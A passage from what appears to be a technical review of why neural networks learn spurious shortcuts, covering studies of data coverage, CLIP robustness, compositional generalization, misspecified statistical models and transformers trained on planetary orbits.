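| Toxic online comments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

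Li and colleagues did not tell the models which cue was spurious or use the hard cases to choose settings. They trained all the classifiers from scratch, which may be why ordinary training did worse on Waterbirds here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. The generative classifiers did not always do much better than simpler remedies. On the portraits, an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of each hair color reached 68.9% on the worst group, almost the same as the generative classifier. On the comments, the generative classifier gained 8 points on the worst group but lost nearly 11 points on familiar data.

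Gradients measured during training on the comments support the gradient-starvation explanation. In the ordinary classifier, the gradients from majority examples soon almost vanished, and those from minority examples later shrank too. In the generative classifier, both stayed at similar levels and rose slightly. When Li and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to predict the text as well as the label, the extra task did not help by itself, and worst-group accuracy stayed at about 35%. Making the text prediction depend on the label, with the same architecture and number of parameters, raised it to 61.4%.

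Making ordinary classifiers larger helped little. Accuracy did not improve on Waterbirds or the tissue images, and on the satellite images it stopped improving at the middle of three sizes. Larger generative classifiers did better on the satellite images and the comments, both on familiar data and on hard cases. But on tissue images from the new hospital, a model 5.5 times as large did clearly worse than the smaller one, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a limited training set. A larger model is therefore not guaranteed to be more robust, even when its training objective discourages shortcuts.

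They also tested when the generative approach helps, using a simplified dataset with one core feature, one spurious feature that was right 90% of the time, and 1,024 noise features. A simple generative method put almost no weight on the spurious feature after only 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands, so more data from the same source did reduce reliance on the shortcut here. But when they made the core feature noisier, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both familiar data and the minority. It gives more weight to features that vary little within a class, which helps only if the core feature is one of them. Classifying images with these models is also too slow for most uses, because the model must process many noisy copies of each picture for every possible label.

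### When more context makes a shortcut available

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. All the steps go into one growing text, and the model can use any part of it to predict the next word. A recursive language model instead opens a separate text for each subproblem, solves the subproblem there and passes only the answer back. For example, to work out (2 × 2)² + 1, it could compute the square in a text that contains nothing about the final addition.

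*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a recursive model with a chain-of-thought model on arithmetic expressions with answers from 0 to 9. Both used the same small transformer architecture and learned from the same worked solutions. The recursive model needed fewer examples to do well on expressions like those in training, but given enough data, the chain-of-thought model caught up. Both were at least 99.6% accurate on solutions up to the longest in training, which had 595 tokens (the short pieces of text these models process). On solutions one and a half to two times that length, the recursive model was right 99.6% of the time and the chain-of-thought model 14.2%.

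The researchers planted shortcuts in the training data to test whether they could cause such failures. In one test, a value computed deep inside each training solution always equaled the final answer, so a model could copy it instead of finishing the calculation. They then broke this link in the test expressions. The chain-of-thought model got 7.0% of them right and gave the planted value 92.7% of the time, while the recursive model got 87.3% right. Across six kinds of planted shortcut, the chain-of-thought model scored at least 99.7% on data like its training data but at most 14.7% once the shortcut failed. The recursive model scored at least 86.0%.

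The planted cues were right in every training example, so nothing in the data contradicted them. The recursive model also had an advantage by design, because it had no access to the cues. The experiment therefore shows that extra context can make a wrong rule easier to learn than the right one, and that hiding the context can prevent this when someone knows which parts are irrelevant. It doesn't show how often large language models fail for this reason.

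Yang and colleagues also prove that a chain-of-thought transformer can imitate the recursive rule with only a constant number of extra layers and a constant-factor increase in parameters. The chain-of-thought model could therefore represent the right rule, but a shorter rule also fit the training examples.

### Why simplicity bias is also useful

A learner without any preference for simple rules would have little reason to do well on new data. For any set of training examples, countless rules fit them perfectly and give arbitrary answers everywhere else. Yang and colleagues use a standard result to show why choosing a short one helps. Suppose a rule takes k bits to describe in a language fixed in advance, and it gets all n training examples right. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new data from the same source is at most

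(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

This is because at most 2ᵏ rules can be described in k bits, and a rule with a substantial error rate is very unlikely to fit a large sample perfectly by luck. When few rules are short enough to be candidates, it is unlikely that any bad one will fit the whole sample. For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound on the error rate is about 0.7%. A rule that memorizes one yes-or-no label per example needs about 100,000 bits, and its bound is about 69%, higher than the 50% error rate of random guessing.

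This result describes an idealized learner that always finds the shortest rule, and gradient descent does not always find it. But the stacked images show a similar benefit in real networks. When the cue was harder than the core feature, the preference for easier features led the networks to ignore the cue, and they stayed about 98 to 99% accurate without it.

The bound also holds for shortcuts, because it covers only data from the same source as the training examples. If "judge by the background" fits those examples and is shorter than "judge by the bird", it gets the better guarantee. The shorter rule is a good choice for data from that source, and collecting more of that data strengthens the guarantee without making the rule any better elsewhere.

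## What wider data coverage repairs

Adding the missing kinds of cases should remove coverage error even if the architecture, objective and training procedure stay the same. Some of the best evidence for this comes from work on CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI introduced in 2021.

CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the web, using a contrastive loss, which rewards placing each image's numbers close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a payphone", and picks the class whose phrase has the numbers closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labeled examples of the task.

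### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

Most ImageNet classifiers lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure. CLIP models lost only about 6, which put their accuracy well above what earlier models' results would predict. They also stood out for their accuracy on sketches, paintings and objects in unusual settings. Learning from language seemed a likely cause of these differences, since CLIP had done so and the earlier classifiers had not.

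In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss. To isolate the effect of training on text, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained a CLIP model on the pictures with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with class labels. The two models were about equally robust, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models.

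They also tried the reverse, keeping varied images but using almost no text. They trained a network on about 15 million Flickr images without captions, then turned it into a classifier using the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and its effective robustness was similar.

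Different prompts did not explain the robustness, and contrastive training on ImageNet pictures produced little or none. Earlier experiments with random subsets had shown that a larger training set alone moves a model along the line but not above it. That left the kinds of images in the training data as the remaining explanation, but Fang and colleagues did not establish what about those images mattered. Varied photographs might produce features that work in any style, or the web data might include many pictures in the same styles as the tests.

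### Training without drawings

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed one style of image from the training data to separate these two explanations (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They used LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, with about 200 million images left after near-duplicates are removed. They labeled 19,000 random images by hand as natural, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers on these labels and extracted 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, using strict cutoffs to keep the two sets clean. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the web collection, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

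They then trained the same CLIP architecture from scratch on several datasets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had also removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
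| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The first two models differ only in their training images. Replacing less than a quarter of the natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. Most of the gap was therefore coverage error.

Adding more natural images did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, the model trained without renditions was about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition tests as a model trained on the same number of random web images. They expect this to hold for larger datasets too. That is an extrapolation, but the ratio was stable over a more than tenfold range of dataset sizes.

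Natural images still helped somewhat, since models that started with more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Some of what a network learns from photographs seems to carry over to drawings, but a small number of drawings helps much more than a large number of extra photographs.

### When a new style does not help with new classes

Adding images in a new style to the training data may not help a model recognize classes missing from those images. A model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats might still fail on sketches of dogs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training smaller CLIP models on photographs of every class and varying which other images they added. The table shows accuracy on sketches of a fixed set of held-out classes.

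| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of held-out classes |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes in the test | 19.2% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of other classes in the test | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of classes outside the test | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches that include the held-out classes | 44.3% |

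Adding four other styles, such as clip art and paintings, raised accuracy by more than 10 points without any sketches from the added collection. Adding sketches of some classes then lowered it slightly. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a new shortcut, which was to assign any sketch to one of the classes that had sketches in training. When they instead used sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test, this shortcut could not cause errors, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. Those sketches came from a different collection, so their style or variety may also have contributed.

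The added sketches linked style to label, much as a second hospital's X-rays made the hospital a useful cue for disease.

Quick doodles were much harder. A model scored 50.7% on doodles of classes that had doodles in its training data, but 1.7% on doodles of other classes. Half of the captions named the picture's style, and the researchers suspected that this contributed to the gap, so they removed the style from all captions. The model's final representations of doodles moved closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on classes without doodles in the training data fell to 0.7%. In earlier layers, the model's processing of doodles still shared less with its processing of other styles, which suggests that it had learned a partly separate way to process doodles. Such a separate process would be unable to use what the model knew about the same objects in photographs.

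Kempf and colleagues also found that ordinary classifiers became more robust when trained on more styles but were consistently less robust than CLIP. They think CLIP's richer captions may be the reason. If so, language may contribute more than Fang and colleagues' experiments suggested, even if the images matter most.

### Covering combinations

Training produces the network's representation, so wider coverage can change it. This is a reply to anyone who accepts all these results but still blames the representation for persistent errors, on the grounds that a good one would not need examples in every style.

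Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to recognize two properties of an object, such as its color and shape. Each property had n possible values, and each value appeared in k combinations during training. With n = 3 and k = 1, the training data might contain only red squares, blue circles and green triangles. Color then predicts shape perfectly, so two rules again fit the data equally well. Uselis and colleagues increased the number of images from 7,500 to 30,000, varying details such as position but adding no new combinations. Accuracy remained 60 to 80% lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones.

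Adding combinations worked much better. When the training data covered less than about 10% of the possible combinations, the networks did no better than guessing on the rest. With 25% to 75% coverage, they reached about 60 to 80% accuracy, and with more than 75% coverage they exceeded 90% accuracy on most datasets. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the unseen combinations to choose the best version of each network.

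The networks' internal features also changed. With wide coverage, the features for a combination came close to being a sum of one part for the color and one for the shape. If u stands for the features of an object, an exact sum would give

u(red circle) = u(red square) − u(blue square) + u(blue circle)

so the three familiar combinations determine where an unseen red circle belongs. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the features add up exactly and their parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough for a simple classifier to get all the others right. For ten colors and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100.

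This is strong evidence that missing data can cause a poor representation, because the same architecture and training procedure produced nearly additive features once the data contained enough combinations. But these features became strong only after the training data covered about three quarters of the combinations, leaving few to predict. Large models already trained on other images, including CLIP, had partly additive features from the start, but they too improved with more combinations.

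Web datasets cover far less than three quarters of all combinations. Uselis and colleagues checked which adjective-noun pairs occur in the captions of 400 million LAION images and found that most never do. Even plausible pairs such as "melted apple" were rare or absent.

### Data size and model size in 194 models

Controlled experiments use small models or a few datasets. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) instead compares 194 public vision-language models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs each.

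The researchers measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on two tests of spurious cues. In CelebA, the hair-color task, the only cue is the person's sex. UrbanCars has two cues, the background and a nearby object. Each picture shows a city or country car on a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. This gives eight groups, and in the hardest ones both cues suggest the wrong answer. The table shows rank correlations across the models.

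| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches into which it divides a picture | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Model size was closely related to ordinary accuracy but barely related to accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars, while training-set size remained a useful predictor on all three tests. On UrbanCars pictures where both cues matched the car, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52. Where both cues were misleading, it fell to 0.16, while the correlation for training-set size was 0.54. Larger models may be better at using context, which helps only when the context points to the right answer.

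Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size, using 26 pairs from 11 groups. On average, the larger model gained 2.6 points on ImageNet but lost 4.2 on the worst group of UrbanCars. On that worst group, the larger model did about 15 points worse in the nine pairs from Google's SigLIP and SigLIP2 families, but about 1.5 points better in the other 17. These results support the view that increasing model size is an unreliable remedy, but not that it generally makes models worse.

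The near-zero correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy also depends on prompt wording. With a standard set of 80 templates instead of the original few, that correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.19, while the correlation between training-set size and accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.49. Training-set size still had the stronger correlation, but model size no longer looked irrelevant.

Data quality seemed to matter as well as quantity. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset of about 2 billion pairs, averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars. Models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which Sarridis and colleagues describe as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between two kinds of car. They attribute the gap of about 25 points to curation alone.

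Other figures in the study make that hard to accept. DFNDR-2B also uses "dataset reinforcement", which adds the outputs of other trained models to the data. DFN-2B, which uses the same kind of filtering without this step, averaged 62.8%, only about 9 points above CommonCrawl-2.5B. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and on CommonPool-1B, an unfiltered dataset of the same scale, both averaged 62.0%, although the filtered data led by 28 points on CelebA. The "unfiltered" label for the CommonCrawl models is also doubtful. Hugging Face's *MetaCLIP model, huge-sized version, patch resolution 14* describes a Meta model that used 2.5 billion CommonCrawl examples and came out of research on data curation. If the study's CommonCrawl models are from the same project, both sides of the comparison used curated data.

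As in the earlier comparisons of public models, these correlations cannot show what caused the differences, because developers with more data often have newer training methods and better filters. Many of the 194 models share a design or a dataset, so they provide far fewer than 194 independent tests. Very weak models also strengthen the correlation with data size. Those trained on only 13 million pairs scored 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars.

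The correlation also cannot separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its variety, because larger web datasets usually contain more kinds of images. The experiments that did separate them found that variety mattered more. Testing this for UrbanCars would require training one model on random samples of different sizes from a single source, then on samples of equal size with different shares of unusual combinations.

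Larger models did better in tests of other cues. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on photographs of animals against common and uncommon backgrounds, and found that larger models and better training data both reduced its reliance on spurious features. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at telling real members of a class from pictures that contained only a misleading cue. However, *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors on the animal photographs mainly to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar animals, so that test may be a weaker measure of reliance on backgrounds than its design suggests.

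### The arithmetic of rare cases

Missing cases cause many errors, and even billions of examples do not supply them all because random collection finds rare cases very slowly. A case that makes up one in ten million examples will appear about 100 times in a billion, and a random sample of ten million has a 37% chance of missing it altogether.

A combination of words can easily be much rarer than either word alone. If one caption in 1,000 contains a certain adjective, one in 10,000 contains a certain noun, and the two occur independently, about one in ten million contains both.

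*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) calculates how this affects a model's overall error. It treats a task as a long list of separate patterns, ranked from most to least common, and assumes that their frequencies follow a power law, with the frequency of the pattern at rank k proportional to k^(−α) and α greater than 1. A smaller α means that rare patterns make up more of the total.

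The chance that D random examples all miss a pattern of frequency p is (1 − p)^D. This is close to 1 when p is far below 1/D and close to 0 when p is far above it. The data therefore cover patterns down to a frequency of about 1/D, which lies at a rank K proportional to D^(1/α). The combined frequency of all the patterns beyond rank K is proportional to K^(−(α−1)). Substituting for K gives

uncovered share ∝ D^(−(α−1)/α)

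Halving the uncovered share requires a dataset 2^(α/(α−1)) times as large. That factor is 4 when α = 2, 8 when α = 1.5 and 64 when α = 1.2. If a model needs 100 occurrences of a pattern to learn it, instead of one, it needs about 100 times as much data to cover the same patterns, but the factor for each further halving stays the same.

An error on a rare case can persist through several generations of a model even if nothing is wrong with the architecture or the objective. When someone knows which cases are missing, collecting them deliberately takes far less data than sampling at random. If a case occurs once in ten million examples, 100 examples chosen for that case provide about as many occurrences as a billion random ones.

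The formula depends on strong simplifications, and Zou and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data. Real patterns are not separate, so learning one may help with another. Covering a case also does not guarantee the model will learn the right rule from it, as the 1,387 blond men in CelebA show. But real vision-language models show similar diminishing returns. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that steady gains in accuracy on a concept required exponentially more training examples of it.

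### Coverage in tasks with several steps

A model may not need to see every combination of parts in its training data to answer multi-step questions, because it can treat some parts as interchangeable. Suppose the training data give the same mayor and the same river for "the capital of France" and "the city with the Louvre", but give the population only for "the capital of France". The model could then substitute one phrase for the other and give the population of "the city with the Louvre".

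*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely. Two fragments are equivalent if, in the training data, they lead to the same answer in at least k shared contexts and never to different answers. In the example, the mayor and the river are two shared contexts. A new question is covered if a chain of substitutions of equivalent fragments connects it to a training example. According to this coverage principle, a learner that relies only on substitution has no basis for answering questions that aren't covered.

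They tested the idea on tasks built from random tables, so that no general knowledge or arithmetic rule could help. In the two-step task, one table turns the first two symbols into an intermediate result, and a second table turns that result and a third symbol into the answer. They trained small transformers from scratch on a version with 50 symbols. On questions outside the covered set, the models stayed at the guessing rate of 1 in 50 however long they trained. With 5,000 examples, at least one shared context covered every question that used only table entries found in training, but the models needed about 20,000 examples to succeed completely. That is roughly a third of the 61,000 possible combinations of those entries.

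The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of symbols n. For the two-step task, Chang and colleagues prove that it grows roughly as n^c, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

so c lies between 2 and 2.5, depending on how many shared contexts the learner needs. The measured value was 2.26, which means that doubling the number of symbols requires about 4.8 times as much data. The number of possible questions grows eightfold, so the model does generalize, but the cost still rises steeply. The measured exponent was 2.43 for a task with two parallel first steps and 2.58 for one with three steps in a row.

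Increasing model size did not slow this growth in required data. The exponents stayed the same from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and a Mamba model also fell within the predicted range on the two-step task. Training the models to write out intermediate results helped much more, lowering the exponent for the three-step task from 2.58 to 1.76. Doubling the number of symbols then required about 3.4 times as much data instead of 6.

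These limits apply to learning by substitution alone. Real tasks often have regularities that random tables lack. For example, a learner that discovers that the order of two numbers does not affect their sum can apply this to numbers it has never encountered. The same operation may also occur at several steps, so practice at one step can help with another.

In one task, models failed even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations, under conditions that were sufficient for the ordinary two-step task. Increasing the model to 1.5 billion parameters made no significant difference. The task's second symbol affected the answer both through the intermediate result and directly, so two fragments with the same intermediate result were interchangeable only if they also had the same second symbol. After 36,000 passes through the data, accuracy reached 96%, but the model had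 formed separate features for the same intermediate result depending on the second symbol. Writing out the intermediate result improved accuracy, but the features still partly depended on that symbol.

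## When the encoding or the model class hides the right rule

Adding drawings to CLIP's training data helped because the network could already represent rules that work for drawings. It would have helped much less if every rule available to the network had been wrong, just as every straight line is wrong for a parabola. Statisticians call such a set of rules a misspecified model class, and since the 1960s they have studied how the rule fitted from such a set changes as data accumulate.

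### More data for a wrong model class

Statisticians often choose among candidate models in one of two ways. Maximum likelihood picks the candidate that gives the observed data the highest probability. Bayesian learning starts with a prior probability for each candidate, multiplies it by the probability the candidate gives the data, and rescales the products so they add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior.

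Both methods favor candidates that are close to the true source of the data. If g is the true distribution and p is a candidate, the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(g, p) = average of [ln g(y) − ln p(y)] over data y from the true source

which is zero if p equals g and positive otherwise. White showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) that the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches a definite limit even when the model class is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved under certain conditions that the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the smallest divergence. More data therefore leads to the least bad candidate, which is still wrong. In a review, Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts this with a poor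 choice of prior. The influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but collecting more data generally does not cure a wrong model class.

The stated confidence can be wrong too. Suppose a model assumes that measurement noise has a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4, and uses n measurements to estimate an average. Its "95%" interval extends 1.96/√n on each side of the estimate, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 2/√n, so the interval contains the true average only 67% of the time. A hundred times as much data makes the interval ten times narrower, but the chance that it contains the true average is still 67%.

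There may also be more than one least bad candidate. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior then need not settle down at all. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two candidates give heads a probability of 1/4 or 3/4. With equal priors, the odds in favor of the second candidate are

3^(heads − tails)

After 10,000 flips, one side will more often than not lead by at least 50, which gives odds of over 10²³ to 1 in favor of one of the two wrong answers. If the flips continue, the lead will keep switching between heads and tails, and the posterior will move from near-certainty in one wrong answer to near-certainty in the other.

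### When averaging wrong models makes predictions worse

A model class can cause trouble even if it contains the best prediction rule and is wrong only about the noise. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which y depends on the first four of many inputs:

y = 0.1(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + noise

In about half of the examples, y and all the inputs are zero, so these examples fit the formula exactly, with no noise. Each candidate is a linear model that uses the first p inputs, with p up to 50 in one experiment and 100 in another. The best predictions come from a model with p = 4, but all the candidates wrongly assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

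Standard Bayesian learning favored models with too many inputs, predicted y badly and underestimated its errors. But it did very well when every example had the same noise variance.

The problem arises because Bayesian learning averages the predictions of many candidates. When all the inputs are zero, the candidates make nearly the same prediction, that y is close to zero. Elsewhere, the predictions of candidates with many inputs differ. The average is therefore precise on the noiseless examples and vague on the noisy ones, which fits the data better than any single candidate can. Bayesian learning favors this better fit even though the combined model's best guess for y is worse.

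More data eventually helped, but recovery took far more examples with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as a strong sign, though not a proof, that Bayesian learning would never recover with infinitely many inputs. They admit that they chose the data to cause trouble, and say that it remains to be studied whether real data have the same effect.

Their remedy changes the learning rule. It raises the probability of the data to a power η, called the learning rate:

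posterior ∝ prior × (probability of the data)^η

Standard Bayesian learning has η = 1, and a smaller η gives the data less weight relative to the prior. SafeBayes chooses η from the data. It needed about twice as many examples as when the model class was right, which is about what one would expect when half of the examples carry little information.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

The model class of a large neural network rarely excludes the right rule, but the way the network receives its input can make that rule hard to learn. Researchers have studied this with planetary orbits, for which the right rule is known. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also accounts for many other kinds of motion:

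F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the bodies' positions at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 AU (1 AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

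The transformer predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. When it generated an orbit 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had stayed where it was.

To find out whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues developed a test called an inductive bias probe. It examines how a trained network generalizes from a few examples of a new task:

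1. Choose the state on which the right rule depends. For orbits, this consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.
2. Create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with a different linear function of the state in each dataset.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, meaning that the copy starts from what the network has already learned and trains a little further.
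4. Have every copy make predictions for the same set of new inputs.
5. For each pair of inputs, measure how similar the predictions are, averaged over the copies.
6. Compare the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

For orbits, the similarity between inputs x and x′ is

I(x, x′) = −average of (m(x) − m(x′))² over the fine-tuned copies m

The probe checks whether the copies give similar answers for inputs with similar states, as a network that generalized from the state would. It does not score them on accuracy, because a hundred examples usually fit several rules. The orbit transformer often failed this test. Its copies gave much the same answer for some orbits with very different states, and clearly different answers for others with nearly identical states.

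Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces directly. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated one-planet systems and ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. Five random samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When the search was run on predictions from the oracle, which was given the true state, it found Newton's formula in all five samples.

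Vafa and colleagues interpret this as the transformer behaving as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one source of test data, so the network's rule did not change between them. A simpler reading is that no short formula describes its predictions well, so the search found a different poor fit each time. Either way, the network had not learned Newton's law in a form it could apply to forces. The oracle succeeded, so the force examples contained enough information for a learner given the state directly.

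### Learning only enough to predict

The training objective may be part of the reason, because a network can predict a legal move without distinguishing boards that allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on the moves of Othello, a board game, where the state is the position of all the pieces. The transformer's top choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time. In the probe, two boards with the same legal moves were more likely to get the same prediction than two boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned another network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

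A network with a poor probe score may still have learned something useful. On a new task, telling which player had more pieces on the board, the trained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, while one that started from scratch reached 75.4%. Probe scores also varied with architecture. On a simpler task, tracking a position along a short line, the transformer scored worse on the probe than the recurrent and state-space networks, which update a running summary as they read.

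### Three changes to the orbit model

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the missing forces to three features of the setup: positions encoded as unrelated tokens, errors that build up as the network generates an orbit, and a long context (the stretch of past positions the network can use). They tested a change to address each one, mostly on simpler data.

The first problem is that a transformer has to learn from the data which bins lie near each other. It represents each bin's token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which starts out random. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbors in space, but at the start of training their embeddings are no more alike than those of bins 3,500 and 12.

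Liu and colleagues searched the embeddings of Vafa and colleagues' trained network for the direction that best matched the true coordinate, and found an R² of about 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, the typical error is about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Gravity depends on distance, so a map this inaccurate would make forces hard to compute. The later layers may recover positions in a more complicated form, however, and the accuracy of the orbit predictions suggests that they do.

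To see what improves the map, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on points from sine waves, a one-dimensional stand-in for orbits. With D training tokens and V bins, the results fit

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

where a smaller 1 − R² means a better map. To keep the quality the same when V grows, D must grow in proportion to V^(1.33/1.15), or about V^1.16. Raising V from 64 to 1,024, the range they tested, is a 16-fold increase and requires about 25 times as much data. To halve 1 − R², one can use about 1.8 times as much data or about 40% fewer bins. Within this range, then, more data can make up for a poor encoding, but changing the encoding is much cheaper.

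The formula does not hold at larger scales. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it gives a 1 − R² of about 0.0000001, whereas the orbit network had about 0.14. Differences between the two tasks and networks would explain some mismatch. But Liu and colleagues also found that, on the sine waves with 7,000 bins, gains slowed markedly as the data grew toward 100 million tokens. Cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map. Lengthening the embeddings beyond about eight numbers per token brought no further improvement.

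Fewer bins also make positions coarser. With 128 bins over 100 AU, each would be almost 0.8 AU wide, too wide to describe the Earth's orbit. The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so it does not need to learn a map.

Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary numbers and found that they worked worse than tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute that to the buildup of small errors, since a network generating an orbit has to use its own predictions as input. In their tests on simulated orbits, the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The network had trained only on exact positions, so they added random noise to the input positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target. The noise supplied a kind of case that the training data had lacked, so the failure was partly a coverage error. With the right amount of noise,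 networks that used ordinary numbers predicted better than networks that used tokens at every size of training set. Without noise, they could do worse than tokens when the training set was large.

The network still did not compute forces precisely. That took the third change, which was to shorten the context from 100 positions to two. By Newton's laws, a planet's next position is approximately

r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(previous) + a × (time step)²

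where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it toward the sun. In Liu and colleagues' units, a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1, and with a time step of 0.2 the bend is 0.04. A network that receives only two positions needs something equivalent to this term to predict well. A network that receives 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done.

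Liu and colleagues then measured how well simple linear formulas could recover the forces and the shape of the ellipse from the network's internal features.

| Positions in the context | Forces (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

Each network learned a rule that is correct for these orbits, but the ellipse rule predicted better because it is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force rule would do better in situations unlike the training data. Adding a second large planet would be a fair test, because the orbits would no longer be simple ellipses.

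The short context also worked because the sun had the same mass in every orbit. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the mass varied between solar systems, so a network would need at least three positions, rather than two, to work out how strongly the sun pulls. The right context length therefore depends on the problem, and Liu and colleagues chose theirs knowing the answer.

These experiments are good evidence that encoding and context affect which rule a network learns, but weaker evidence that the three changes would fix the original model. Liu and colleagues used one planet and one time step instead of several planets and two time steps. They also looked for forces in the network's features instead of repeating the inductive bias probe, and a network can have a feature without using it on a new task. Researchers could also check whether generated orbits obey physical laws. *Where Structure Enters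 a World Model* (2026) measures how far angular momentum, which should stay constant, drifts as a transformer generates an orbit.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

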